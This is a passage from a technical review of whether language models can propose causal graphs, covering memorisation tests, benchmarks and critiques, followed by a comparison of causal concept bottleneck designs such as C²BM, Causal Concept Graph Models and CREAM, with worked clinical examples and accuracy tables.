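The tests disagree partly because they use different graphs and models, and partly because they detect different kinds of memory. Asking a model to recite a graph tests whether it can retrieve the graph by its title. Changing the variable names tests whether the model depends on particular words. Neither test can detect whether the model has learned many separate facts, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, from texts that never mention the benchmark.

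A model's reliability may still depend on such facts. The August study cites work by Tao Feng and colleagues (2025) as evidence that a model's causal judgments may depend on the context and on how often a relation appears in its training text. A model that only repeats known facts could still help. Srivastava's team point out that a scientist's graph usually mixes familiar variables with new ones, and such a model could fill in the familiar part. But it may be least reliable for the new variables, where the scientist most needs help.

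### Graphs that appeared after training

The most direct way to rule out recitation is to use graphs that did not exist when the model was trained. Srivastava and colleagues collected four from recent papers and tested GPT-4-era models on them. They compared two ways of asking for arrows, the breadth-first search and separate questions about each pair, with seven statistical methods:

| Graph | Variables | True arrows | F1, breadth-first | F1, pairwise | F1, best statistical method |
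|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the lungs | 11 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 11 | 19 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Swedish bus delays | 11 | 10 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| COVID-19 complications | 63 | 138 | 0.05 | not run | 0.04 |

The breadth-first method had scored 0.93 on Asia. The drop could mean that memorisation had inflated the older scores, but the new graphs are also harder. They cover specialised subjects, and the statistical methods, which don't rely on memorised text, also did badly on some of them. The difference between 0.93 and 0.56 therefore does not measure how much memorisation helped.

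In the memory tests, the team gave the model the name and variables of each graph and asked for the arrows. It scored 0.00 on all four graphs, yet it reached 0.56 and 0.60 on two of them with the breadth-first questions. The zeros are puzzling because simple guesses about Alzheimer's disease should have produced at least a few correct arrows. They are probably due partly to how the test asked for the arrows or scored them.

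Models often do worse on unfamiliar graphs, but not always. Zhang's team tried three more recent graphs that models were less likely to have seen, though the graphs may have appeared before training ended. Without any data, OpenAI's o3 came much closer to one reference graph than the best statistical method did with 100 examples (a distance of 16 against 31). It did much worse than the best statistical method on another graph (45 against 29) and slightly worse on the third.

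Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CausalArena* that any fixed public benchmark can end up in later training data, so a graph that is new to current models may not be new to later ones. Their benchmark tests programs that learn graphs from numerical data, but the same concern applies to language models. They published half of their 1,200 simulated systems at first and kept the rest for later rounds.

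### When the reference graph is disputable

All these scores treat the published graph as the truth, though the experts behind it sometimes disagreed. Five specialists contributed to the Alzheimer's graph, which includes every arrow that at least two of them drew. An arrow could therefore count as true even if three specialists had left it out, and a model's arrow would count as an error if only one specialist had drawn it. Nobody knows the full graph for the Swedish bus delays, so the experts listed some arrows that must exist and some that cannot.

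A graph can also omit an arrow because of how much detail its makers chose to include. The August study acknowledges that it had only one reference graph for each subject and that some of the "false" arrows may be causally plausible.

This uncertainty matters most for small differences on small graphs, and it can't explain most of the excess arrows in large ones. If the reference graph in the 50-variable example were missing another 100 true arrows and the model had proposed all of them, precision would rise only from 10% to 23%.

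### Can a language model discover causes?

Early results suggested that language models could take over much of this work. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kıcıman et al., 2023) reported that models could often judge how two variables were related from their descriptions, without any measurements. Later studies tested whole graphs, mostly the old public ones, and some reported that language models alone beat statistical methods.

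Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* that a language model should not be used to determine whether an arrow exists or which way it points, either directly or as an input to a statistical method.

Their first argument concerns what language models learn. A language model predicts each word from all the words before it:

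P(*x*₁, …, *x*_T) = P(*x*₁) × P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × P(*x*_T | *x*₁, …, *x*_{T−1})

A causal graph gives each variable a probability that depends only on its direct causes. Suppose rain makes the ground wet, and the wet ground makes people walk carefully. Once we know that the ground is wet, knowing that it rained doesn't help us predict how people walk. But a language model writing a sentence about walking still uses the earlier word "rain".

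This shows that training on text does not guarantee a correct causal graph, though a model may still produce one. The first formula describes words, not the events in the causal graph, and a model that predicts words well can learn to complete "bronchitis is caused by" correctly. As Wu's team note, the formula holds for any sequence of words, including a textbook of true causal claims.

Their second argument is about combining sources. Several methods add a score for how well a graph fits the data to a score for how well it matches the model's claims. Wu and colleagues object that the two scores have different scales and that adding them has no sound mathematical basis. If the second score is the logarithm of a genuine prior probability, however, adding the two is exactly what Bayes' rule requires:

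log P(graph | data) = log P(data | graph) + log P(graph) + constant

The objection is much stronger if the model's confidence is not a reliable probability, and the error rates above suggest that it often is not. Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to a false arrow that does not improve the fit. If the program treats that confidence as a probability, it adds log(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.9 to the score. If the arrow adds one parameter, the penalty under the Bayesian information criterion is 2.3 with 100 examples and 4.6 with 10,000, so the false arrow would enter the graph only with the smaller dataset. If the program instead used a probability of 10%, the precision in the 50-variable example, the prior would lower the score by 2.2 and the arrow would stay out in both cases.

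Wu's team also report that putting correct answers into a prompt can inflate a method's results, and they think this helps explain the favourable results in the literature.

They would still let a language model guide the search, for instance by suggesting a starting graph or which changes to try first, as long as graphs are scored only on the data. This is a sensible safeguard against false links, but it is less clear how the search would choose arrow directions that the data don't determine. If it starts from the model's graph, it may keep the model's directions because changing them doesn't improve the score. The alternative is to leave those arrows undirected, which gives up the part of the task that language models have done best.

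Srivastava and colleagues, including Amit Sharma, who also co-wrote the 2023 paper, take a middle position. They call for new benchmarks each year, drawn from recent science, and for methods that combine a model's knowledge with data. On their first three graphs, a simple combination beat either source alone. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) warns that once a model's claims and the statistical evidence are in the same graph, they are difficult to tell apart. A builder could reduce this problem by recording where each arrow came from.

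### What the strongest models of late 2026 can do

Part of the dispute is about the word "discover". Discovering a cause means working it out from evidence, whereas proposing an arrow from two variable names draws on existing knowledge. Recent models have become much better at working out causes from evidence.

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Each model worked as an agent in a simulated system whose variables had random strings for names, so knowledge of the subject could not help. It had to find the direct causes of one outcome with a limited budget for observations and experiments. In one comparison, GPT-6 Astra found exactly the right set every time. Two other models also ran controlled experiments without being told to, and they found exactly the right set 60% and 53% of the time.

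A standard statistical procedure, which runs one controlled experiment for each candidate cause, succeeded in 299 of 300 trials under the same budget rule. GPT-6 Astra's result therefore shows that it can plan and carry out a known method on its own. This refutes a blanket claim that language models cannot discover causes, though Wu's team was writing about models that read text or tables of observations.

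Distinguishing direct from indirect effects was difficult here too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right causes in 14 of 15 systems when the researchers supplied experiments that held all the other candidates fixed, but in only 9 of 15 when the experiments changed one variable and let its effects spread through the others. Agents can also struggle with larger graphs. In *CausaLab* (2026), GPT-5.2 recovered every three-variable graph perfectly but did worse on graphs with six or seven variables.

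The name-based error rates described here come from models weaker than the strongest current ones: open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters, small commercial models, and older systems such as GPT-4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tests with GPT-5.2 are more recent, but they include corrections from data, so they don't measure how often it is right from names alone. More capable models should know more about most subjects, but the gains in these tests were uneven. On Alarm, o3-pro had a distance of 45, worse than the older GPT-4o's 32. A model of late 2026 may well have a false-positive rate below the 30% in the 50-variable example, but the rate would have to fall almost ninefold before half of the proposed arrows were right.

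## How a prediction is computed along the graph

A causal graph only limits which variables can influence which others. To make a prediction, a model also needs functions that turn an x-ray or a patient's record into values for those variables and pass the values along the arrows.

### Two faults of the flat bottleneck

A flat bottleneck splits the calculation into two parts:

P(target, concepts | input) = P(target | concepts) × P(concepts | input)

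The standard version also estimates each concept separately, so a nurse who corrects "smoker" leaves the estimate for bronchitis as it was.

Another fault appears when someone sets a variable to see what would follow. Suppose the model's reading of bronchitis is right 80% of the time, whether or not the patient has the disease. Because the reading is unreliable, smoking now helps predict breathlessness, and a flat model trained on these readings will use it. When the reading is "absent", 27% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers still have bronchitis, so the model's best predictions of breathlessness are 29% for smokers and 17% for non-smokers.

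A doctor then asks what would happen if the patient's bronchitis were cured, and sets the variable to "absent". The right answer is 10% for smokers and non-smokers alike. The flat model still gives 29% for smokers and 17% for non-smokers, because it treats the doctor's "absent" like one of its own unreliable readings and uses smoking as a direct input to the prediction. In a graph bottleneck with the right arrows, smoking can affect the prediction only through bronchitis, so once the doctor has set bronchitis, the value of "smoker" makes no difference.

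### Causally reliable concept bottleneck models

De Felice and colleagues abbreviate the name of their design to C²BM. It takes a finished graph and a set of annotated examples, and computes a prediction as follows:

1. The program keeps the target and the variables that lead to it. If the target is breathlessness, it drops the x-ray result from the clinic graph, because no path runs from the x-ray to breathlessness.
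2. An encoder *g* turns the input *X* into one hidden vector for each variable, *U*ᵢ = *g*(*X*)ᵢ. These vectors take the place of the outside influences in a structural causal model.
3. For each variable with no parents, a small network reads the value from that variable's hidden vector.
4. For every other variable, a further network *r*ᵢ turns the hidden vector into one weight per parent, θᵢ = *r*ᵢ(*U*ᵢ). A network that produces the weights of another function is called a hypernetwork.
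5. The variable's value is the weighted sum of its parents' values, *V*ᵢ = Σⱼ θᵢⱼ*V*ⱼ, which the program rescales to a probability. It repeats steps 4 and 5 down the graph until it reaches the target.

This version of the running example uses invented numbers and simplifies the method by giving each variable a single score, its log-odds, where 0 means a probability of 50%. Suppose a patient's record suggests that she does not smoke, and the network for smoking gives a score of −2. From the same record, the hypernetworks set the weight from smoking to bronchitis at 0.5 and the weight from bronchitis to breathlessness at 0.8.

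| Variable | Calculation | Score | Probability | Score if she smokes | Probability if she smokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | read from its hidden vector | −2 | 12% | +2 (set by the nurse) | 88% |
| Bronchitis | 0.5 × smoking | −1 | 27% | +1 | 73% |
| Breathlessness | 0.8 × bronchitis | −0.8 | 31% | +0.8 | 69% |

The last two columns show what happens if the nurse learns that the patient does smoke and the program replaces −2 with +2. Both later variables change, but the weights stay the same because they depend only on the original record.

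Another patient with the same smoking score could get different weights. With weights of 0.2 and 1.5, her probability would be 40% for bronchitis and 35% for breathlessness. Because the model can use a different straight line for each patient, a simple sum can approximate a complicated relationship. The varying weights also leave considerable room for the input to affect the prediction.

A weight can be negative. De Felice's team illustrate their trained model with a patient from the fictitious clinic who almost certainly has lung cancer. The graph combines tuberculosis and lung cancer into one variable, "either", with an arrow to breathlessness. For this patient, that arrow's weight is so strongly negative that it outweighs the effect of bronchitis, and the model predicts no breathlessness. In the clinic's figures, tuberculosis and lung cancer both make breathlessness more likely, so the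 arrow is correctly placed but its effect has the wrong sign. Changing lung cancer to "absent" would presumably push the prediction towards breathlessness.

The team claim only to approximate the outcomes, not to find the true functions. They say this approximation and the graph are enough to compute reliable interventions. Their own example makes that hard to accept in general, because a model can match a patient's actual outcome with weights that would predict the wrong change under an intervention.

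All the networks train together. They adjust their parameters to maximise the log-probability of the annotations, added up over examples and variables:

Σ (over examples) Σᵢ log P(*V*ᵢ | parents of *V*ᵢ, *U*ᵢ; θᵢ)

If the patient in the table smokes, has bronchitis and is breathless, and the model gives these facts probabilities of 88%, 73% and 69%, she contributes log 0.88 + log 0.73 + log 0.69 ≈ −0.81. A perfect prediction would contribute 0. In their experiments, the team gave the concepts a weight of 0.8 and the target 0.2. During training, they also replaced some estimates at random with true values, so that the later parts of the model were also trained on corrected inputs.

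### Learning the graph together with the predictor

The Causal Concept Graph Models of Dominici and colleagues do not need a finished graph. At the start of training, every variable may depend on every other. But if bronchitis depends on breathlessness and breathlessness depends on bronchitis, the program cannot compute either one first.

Their solution is to give each variable a copy. The program first estimates all the copies directly from the input. It then predicts each variable from the copies of the others and from the variable's own hidden vector:

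P(*v*ᵢ | copies of its parents, *u*ᵢ)

All arrows run from copies to variables, so no calculation depends on its own result. After training has removed the loops, the program no longer needs most of the copies. It starts from the variables without parents, predicts their effects, and uses those predictions to compute the next variables down the graph.

The graph itself is a table of numbers *a*ᵢⱼ, one for each possible arrow. Training adjusts them together with the rest of the model, and a threshold deletes weak arrows. A penalty discourages loops:

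Tr[(*I* + (β/*k*) *A*²)ᵏ] − *k*

Here *k* is the number of variables, *I* is the identity matrix, β is a positive constant, *A*² contains the square of each *a*ᵢⱼ, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. A diagonal entry of the matrix power exceeds 1 only if some path leads from a variable back to itself. With two variables, β = 2, and an arrow of strength 1 in each direction, every entry of the matrix in round brackets is 1 and every entry of its square is 2, so the penalty is 4 − 2 = 2. If one arrow is removed, both diagonal entries of the square are 1 and the penalty is 2 − 2 = 0.

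The full training objective has three terms: the error in the copies, the error in each variable when the program supplies the true values of the others, and the loop penalty. Supplying true values prepares the model for corrections, and the team also uses it to reduce leakage.

Neither these terms nor the starting values test whether an arrow points from cause to effect. Each *a*ᵢⱼ starts at the conditional entropy of one variable given the other, which measures how uncertain the first remains once the second is known. The team chose this measure because it can differ between the two directions. But that difference always equals the difference between the entropies of the variables on their own, so it depends only on how evenly each variable splits the population. In the running example, the two values are 0.926 and 0.933 bits, and they differ only because smoking splits the population 50–50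 and bronchitis splits it 45–55.

The published examples on photographs of celebrities show that the direction of an arrow may mean little. In one learned graph, "attractive" points to "wearing lipstick". In a separate what-if example, setting "wearing lipstick" to yes changes "attractive" from no to yes, which requires a path in the opposite direction. A graph without loops cannot contain both, so the examples probably come from different trained models or from one that kept a loop. This is compatible with the team's aim of showing the model's inference rather than causes in the world.

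The team also tested a version that takes a graph from a causal search and keeps it fixed while the rest of the model trains. The search was too slow for one of their four datasets.

An arrow in these models carries more than a single number. Each concept has two vectors, *c*⁺ for "present" and *c*⁻ for "absent", which the encoder computes from the input. If *v* is the estimated probability that the concept is present, its effects receive the mixture

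*v* *c*⁺ + (1 − *v*) *c*⁻

Correcting an estimate of 0.2 to "present" replaces a blend of 20% *c*⁺ and 80% *c*⁻ with *c*⁺ alone.

### Masking connections to follow a given graph

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler method called CREAM. The user supplies a graph, and the program multiplies the network's connections by a mask of ones and zeros, permanently removing those multiplied by zero. In the paper's graph for pictures of clothing, "clothes" points to "tops", and "tops" points to "T-shirt", "pullover" and "shirt". The score for "T-shirt" therefore has no connection to "shoes".

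The graph can also include two-way links for concepts that merely occur together, such as the colours of different parts of a bird. The team use causal models as an analogy and do not require the arrows to be causal. For example, their graph for detecting smiles has an arrow from "high cheekbones" to "smiling", although smiling lifts the cheeks.

Unlike the other two designs, CREAM computes a concept's score from the concept's hidden vector and those of its parents, without using the parents' values. Overwriting the value of "smoker" would therefore leave "bronchitis" unchanged. To pass a correction on, the program has to calculate the hidden number that would have produced the corrected value, then rerun the calculation with it.

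Suppose the score for smoking is 4*z*₁ − 2 and the score for bronchitis is *z*₂ + *z*₁ − 1, where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the hidden numbers for the two concepts. With *z*₁ = 0 and *z*₂ = 0.7, the probabilities are 12% for smoking and 43% for bronchitis. If a nurse corrects the smoking score to +2, the program solves for *z*₁ and gets 1, which raises the probability of bronchitis to 67%. This works only if each concept has a single hidden number, because with several, many combinations could give the same score.

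CREAM can also include a side channel for cases where the concepts do not determine the target. For example, "clothes" and "tops" cannot separate a T-shirt from a pullover. The side channel adds one number per class, computed directly from the image. During training, the program switches the whole channel off at random, in about 80% of steps by default, so that the model learns to predict as well as it can from the concepts alone and does not rely too much on the channel.

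Kalampalikis's team measure how well this works by the concepts' share of the model's predictive power. Suppose the concepts alone reduce the prediction error by 0.8 units, the side channel alone by 0.5, and both together by 1.0. Adding the concepts to the side channel then reduces the error by a further 0.5, so the concepts' contribution is the average of 0.8 and 0.5, which is 0.65. Adding the side channel to the concepts reduces the error by a further 0.2, so the side channel's contribution is the average of 0.5 and 0.2, which is 0.35. The concepts' share is 0.65 of the total 1.0, or 65%.

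The team recommend keeping the concepts' share above 50%, and their main models reached 80% to 96%. These figures are averages over the whole test set. Once the model has predicted "tops", the choice between a T-shirt and a pullover must come from the side channel, whatever the overall share. A person's corrections to the concepts do not affect the side channel. If the concepts' share is close to zero, correcting them has no effect on the prediction.

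The three designs compare as follows:

| | C²BM | Causal Concept Graph Model | CREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given | Concept annotations and a graph | Concept annotations; a graph is optional | Concept annotations and a graph, which may have two-way links |
| Learned | The encoder and the networks that set the weights | The encoder, the predictors and usually the graph | The hidden vectors and the unmasked connections |
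| What an arrow carries | The parent's value, times a weight set by the input | A vector that depends on the parent's value | The parent's hidden vector |
| Passing on a correction | Automatic | Automatic | Requires working backwards |
| Intended meaning of the arrows | Causes in the world | The model's inference | Reasoning chosen by the user |

In Kalampalikis's tests on clothing images, CREAM took about twice as long to train as a flat bottleneck, while a C²BM took 12 to 15 times as long.

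### Correcting an estimate and changing a fact

A nurse who corrects the value of "smoker" gives the model better information without changing the patient, whereas a doctor who asks what a cure would do is asking about a change in the patient. These call for different calculations, but graph bottlenecks generally treat both as interventions and update only the variables downstream of the changed one.

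Treating a correction as an intervention rather than an observation makes no difference for smoking, because nothing in the graph causes smoking, but it can for bronchitis. If a doctor confirms that a patient has bronchitis, the patient is more likely to be a smoker (67% instead of 50%), and therefore more likely to have lung cancer. Using the clinic's figures, the probability of lung cancer rises from 5.5% to 7%. A graph bottleneck that treats the doctor's correction as an intervention leaves the probability at 5.5%.

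Stochastic concept bottleneck models, which De Felice's team compared with their own, learn how the concepts correlate and use a correction to one concept to update all the others. De Felice's team object that this also spreads accidental correlations from the training data. That is a fair concern if the model will be used in a new setting. But some correlations come from real common causes, and a model that leaves them out doesn't make full use of a doctor's correction.

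Even for a true intervention, the exact answer is harder to compute than the diagram suggests. Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, trace the difficulty to the input. The model wants the probability of a set of concept values *a*, given the input *x*, after an intervention. By Bayes' rule,

P_do(*a* | *x*) ∝ P_do(*a*) × P_do(*x* | *a*)

where "do" marks probabilities after the intervention. The graph supplies the first factor. The second would require a model of how the concepts generate entire x-rays or photographs, including after an intervention that nobody has carried out.

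If the concepts are the only direct causes of the input, the formula simplifies to

P_do(*a* | *x*) ∝ [P_do(*a*) / P(*a*)] × P(*a* | *x*)

and a bottleneck with a graph can compute every part of it. Take the running example with a cure that sets bronchitis to "absent", and a record that contains no information. The formula gives 50% smokers, which is correct because a cure does not change who smokes. Conditioning on "absent" in the ordinary way would give 36%.

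Real inputs usually have other causes, such as the x-ray machine or the way a doctor writes notes, so Chen and Zhao use an approximation. They convert the graph into a circuit of sums and products that computes probabilities after an intervention exactly, then multiply these by the neural network's estimates from the input and rescale. When the test inputs resembled the training data, their model was only slightly better than five others on most of the five datasets. When the test inputs differed, for example because a misleading correlation had changed, it did much better for any given number of corrections, as one would expect, since the network's own estimates are least reliable in those cases. The method needs a correct graph with no hidden common causes, and the circuit can become very large.

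### How far corrections travel

De Felice's team tested corrections on simulated data and images by replacing the model's estimates with true values, starting at the top of each graph and moving down level by level. After each step they measured accuracy on the variables further down, including the target. C²BM gained more accuracy from fewer corrections than the flat and stochastic models.

Part of this advantage comes from how they measured it. In a flat bottleneck, correcting one concept cannot improve another, so a score that averages over concepts will favour a model in which it can. When the team corrected single concepts and looked only at the target, the improvements were similar across models. The extra benefit was in the intermediate concepts, which matters more to a doctor who wants the whole explanation to be right than to one who only wants the diagnosis.

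Dominici's team also found that, on photographs of faces, correcting seven groups of concepts raised accuracy on the remaining variables by about 15 percentage points. The flat models needed corrections to all the concepts for a similar gain.

Kalampalikis and colleagues report less encouraging results. In the clothing graph, "clothes" and "goods" affect the target only through other concepts. Correcting these two hardly changed target accuracy, either in CREAM or in a Causal Concept Graph Model that used the same graph. On faces, C²BM's accuracy barely changed until the team had corrected more than five of the seven concepts.

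These results suggest that each concept's prediction depends mainly on its own hidden vector and very little on its parents. If so, the arrows carry almost no information. The clothing test is weak evidence for this, because the models already got about 99% of the concepts right, which left few errors to correct. Still, the explanation is plausible for all three designs, because each gives every concept its own information from the input, and training doesn't force the model to use a concept's parents when that information is enough.

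### The coloured digits

De Felice's team used the coloured digits to test whether a correct graph protects a model from a misleading correlation. The language model had correctly removed the link between colour and oddness from the graph. The model being tested had to classify each digit as odd or even, with the digit and its colour as concepts. In the training images only the odd digits were green, and in the test images only the even ones were.

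C²BM's graph therefore contained no arrow from colour to the answer, while the flat models kept theirs. Every model, including C²BM, still failed on the test images. The missing arrow stopped the variable named "colour" from affecting the answer, but the encoder had still learned to use the green ink when it estimated the digit, and the graph does not show this influence. For example, the encoder might classify a green 4 as a 9, and the model would then correctly derive "odd" from the wrong digit.

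When the team supplied the true digit, C²BM's accuracy rose to about 90%, improving more than any other model's. A flat model given the correct digit still has an arrow from colour, which pushes its prediction for a green 4 towards "odd". Correcting the colour changed nothing in any model, probably because colour is easy to see and the models had already estimated it correctly.

Since the digit determines the answer, a model that used only the corrected digit should have reached 100% accuracy. The remaining errors probably come from the weights, which C²BM computes from the same coloured image.

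The graph made C²BM easier to correct, but the model's predictions were no safer without a user's help. To benefit from the graph, a user would need to know that the model had misread the digit.

### Blocking a path in a hiring decision

In the hiring experiment, De Felice's team added two invented variables to the photographs of celebrities. A film role calls for a pointy nose, but the hiring manager favours attractive applicants:

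- "Qualified" is true if the person is attractive, or wears both heavy makeup and lipstick.
- "Should be hired" is true if the person is qualified and has a pointy nose.

The team measured the causal concept effect of "attractive", which is the average change in the predicted probability of hiring when the program switches that variable from no to yes. They then held "qualified" constant and measured the effect again. With "qualified" held constant, the effect was 0.0% in C²BM. It fell from 30.9% to 14.8% in the stochastic model and rose from 12.3% to 21.9% in a flat model with a linear predictor.

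The flat and stochastic models connect "attractive" directly to the target, so "attractive" can still affect the prediction after "qualified" is fixed. In C²BM, "attractive" reaches the target only through "qualified", so once "qualified" is fixed, changing "attractive" has zero effect on the prediction. Dominici et al. found the same in their own models. After they fixed all of a variable's direct effects, its influence on the target was exactly zero on all four datasets. In flat models, the influence was 98% to 106% of its original size, so it sometimes grew.

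A guaranteed zero is useful because an auditor can verify it from the diagram before anyone uses the model. But it covers only the variable named "attractive". The experiment switches that variable and leaves the photograph unchanged, so the encoder still computes the hidden vectors for "pointy nose" and "should be hired" from the whole face. Testing whether attractiveness itself affects the decision would require changing the photographs.

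Holding "qualified" constant also blocks every other influence that passes through it. This is harmless here because the manager's idea of a qualified applicant is based entirely on bias. In a real company, the same step would keep actual qualifications from affecting the prediction. Removing only the arrow from "attractive" to "qualified" would be more precise, but the model would then need retraining or a rule for computing "qualified" without "attractive".

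The zero also doesn't show how the manager behaves. If the manager sometimes hired attractive people whether or not they counted as qualified, but the graph had no direct arrow from attractiveness to hiring, the model would still show an effect of 0.0% after the block. De Felice's team could rule this out because they had written the hiring rules themselves, just as they had chosen the colours of the digits.

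Real data usually has no such answer key. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) notes that choosing reasonable functions for a causal model typically takes detailed knowledge of the subject, and that no automated method can verify the result. To test the model in the bronchitis example, a clinic would have to treat some patients and not others, and check whether breathlessness falls by as much as the model predicts.

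## What the constraint costs in accuracy

A bottleneck discards any information its named variables don't capture, so it may predict less accurately than an opaque model trained on the same inputs. How much accuracy it loses depends mainly on which variables are missing from the graph.

### The accuracy ceiling

A predictor that receives only the true concept values has to give the same answer for every patient with the same values. The best it can do is choose the more common outcome in each such group. If *c* is a combination of concept values and *y* an outcome, its accuracy cannot exceed

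Σ (over *c*) P(*c*) × max (over *y*) P(*y* | *c*)

In the running example, if half the population smokes, 45% of people have bronchitis. Predicting breathlessness for everyone with bronchitis is right 80% of the time, and predicting no breathlessness for everyone else is right 90% of the time. A predictor given only bronchitis status can therefore be at most 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.9 = 85.5% accurate, compared with the 60.5% calculated earlier for one given only smoking status.

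| Concepts the predictor receives | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| None | 58.5% |
| Smoking | 60.5% |
| Bronchitis | 85.5% |
| Smoking and bronchitis | 85.5% |

One well-chosen concept can give more accurate predictions than many poorly chosen ones. Predicting breathlessness from smoking alone is barely more accurate than predicting "not breathless" for everyone, and smoking adds no accuracy once the list includes bronchitis.

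Real models have to estimate the concepts. If a model identifies bronchitis correctly only 80% of the time, the best possible accuracy falls from 85.5% to 71.3%. If the patient's record contains no other useful information, an opaque model using the same record can't exceed 71.3% either, so the bottleneck isn't responsible for this loss. The bottleneck reduces accuracy only when the input contains information about the target that the concepts don't capture.

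Kalampalikis and colleagues measured the accuracy ceiling on real images by training a classifier on the true concept values. In their clothing graph, six concepts lead directly to ten equally common classes. The classifier has one best guess for each concept, so it can get at most six of the ten classes right, and it scored exactly 60%. An opaque model scored 92.7%, while three bottleneck models that stayed under the ceiling scored between 52% and 58%. When the team added three concepts about seasons, the ceiling rose to 100% and the same three models scored 91% to 92%, so the missing concepts had accounted for almost all of the lost accuracy.

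Some models scored over 90% even with the incomplete list, because information about the image reached the prediction by other routes.

A high ceiling doesn't guarantee high accuracy. On the bird photographs, the true concepts identify the species 100% of the time, but the opaque model scored 74.9% and an ordinary flat bottleneck 73.8%. The 100% is less impressive than it looks because all photographs of a species share one set of annotations.

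Bottleneck models can be more accurate than an opaque model. In a task of detecting smiling from seven facial concepts, seven of the nine bottleneck models beat the opaque model's accuracy of 78.5%, and the best reached 81.7%. This may be because the concept annotations gave the bottleneck models extra information during training.

### The price of answering what-if questions

In *From Black-box to Causal-box* (Columbia University technical report R-127, May 2025), Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim identify a different drawback. They consider questions such as "What would the model predict for this patient if she had never smoked?" The answer has to account for smoking's effects on other concepts, such as bronchitis, which she might not have if she had never smoked.

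Their definition applies to a model design, the choice of which features the predictor uses. A design is causally interpretable for a question if any two models of that design that match on all the observational data also give the same answer.

The running example shows how a design can fail. Suppose a model predicts breathlessness from bronchitis, and the patient is a smoker with bronchitis. Would she have bronchitis if she had never smoked? Two accounts fit the data equally well:

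- One random number per person settles the matter. Smokers get bronchitis if it is below 0.6, and non-smokers if it is below 0.3. This patient's number must be below 0.6, so the chance that it is also below 0.3 is 50%.
- Two separate random numbers apply, one for life as a smoker and one for life as a non-smoker. Her bronchitis as a smoker then reveals nothing about the other case, and the chance is 30%.

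The predicted probability of breathlessness is 45% under the first account and 31% under the second. More data of the same kind would not show which is correct, since both accounts imply that 60% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers have bronchitis. Hwang and colleagues make the same point using smiling and high cheekbones as the variables.

They prove that a design can answer a question about changing a variable *W* if and only if every feature it uses is either *W* itself or something that *W* does not affect. For a list of questions about *W*₁, *W*₂ and so on, there is a single largest set of features that works for all of them:

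largest set = intersection over *i* of (*W*ᵢ and everything *W*ᵢ does not affect)

Finding this set requires knowing what each *W*ᵢ affects, but not the rest of the graph. The answer is then easy to compute by estimating the allowed features from the input, replacing the value of *W*, and predicting as usual.

In the running example, a model that must answer a question about smoking can use only smoking as a feature, which limits its accuracy to 60.5%. A model that must answer a question about bronchitis can use both features, which raises the limit to 85.5%. Being able to answer the smoking question therefore lowers the maximum accuracy by 25 percentage points. In general, adding questions can never enlarge the largest set of usable features, and adding features can never increase the number of answerable questions. This theorem doesn't quantify the loss in accuracy, and there is no loss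 when the dropped feature adds no information.

An opaque model fails for every question because its input image is an effect of the concepts. A model that combines concepts with other information from the image fails for the same reason. This seems to include the graph bottlenecks that compute a hidden vector for each concept from the input.

This definition is demanding. If a user changes "smoker" in a graph bottleneck, the program still returns an answer, which may be enough for an auditor who only wants to know how this model responds. The theorem matters to someone who wants the answer to be true of the patient, because another model with identical predictions could give a different answer.

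To test the theory, the team made 60,000 pictures of coloured handwritten digits, some with a bar at the top. Whether the digit was 5 or higher affected whether the bar appeared and was correlated with the colour. The target depended on all three features plus random noise. Of the four models tested, the one that used all three features was the most accurate, and the one that used only the digit was the least accurate. The formulas used to generate the data imply a maximum accuracy of 90% with all three features and about 85% with digit and colour, the largest set that allows questions about changing the digit. For those questions, the estimates were correct from the two models that did not use the bar and wrong from the two that did. All four models could be used to answer questions about colour, which affected neither of the other features.

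The team also predicted attractiveness in photographs of celebrities. A model that used only smiling and gender consistently predicted a higher score if the person smiled. Models that also used cheekbones, which smiling raises, often did not. The team notes that the first result fits common sense, but it is weaker evidence than the digit results because nobody has the true answers for these photographs.

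### Graph, flat and opaque models compared

De Felice and colleagues made the broadest comparison. The table shows accuracy on the target, in percent, averaged over five runs. The embedding model is a flat bottleneck that represents each concept by a vector, and the stochastic model learns how the concepts correlate. In the last two rows, the team removed most of the concepts:

| Data | Opaque | Flat, linear | Flat, embedding | Stochastic | C²BM (graph) |
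|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (the fictitious clinic) | 71.0 | 71.2 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 71.4 |
| Sachs | 65.8 | 65.4 | 65.9 | 66.3 | 65.3 |
| Insurance | 66.8 | 67.1 | 66.7 | 67.1 | 66.4 |
| Alarm | 62.8 | 62.7 | 60.8 | 63.4 | 62.5 |
| Hailfinder | 72.0 | 72.2 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 74.1 |
| Coloured digits | 91.2 | 93.9 | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.2 |
| Celebrity faces | 75.0 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 72.2 | 74.7 |
| Birds | 60.3 | 56.8 | 56.2 | 59.9 | 58.1 |
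| Chest x-rays | 80.0 | 76.6 | 80.1 | 78.4 | 80.5 |
| Asia, smoking only | 71.0 | 56.0 | 69.7 | 61.8 | 70.8 |
| Alarm, six concepts | 62.8 | 52.7 | 61.8 | 53.5 | 60.5 |

With the full lists of concepts, C²BM was at most half a point below the opaque model on every dataset except the birds, where it was 2.2 points behind. The target for the birds was an invented "survival" score that the team calculated from other concepts on the list, so those concepts were enough to predict it with 100% accuracy. The loss must therefore have come from estimating the concepts or from training, rather than from missing variables.

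On faces and x-rays, the linear flat model lost three to four points of accuracy and C²BM lost almost none. The embedding model did about as well as C²BM without any arrows between concepts. Both of these models pass on more information from the image than the concept values alone, which is a simpler explanation for their accuracy than the causal graph.

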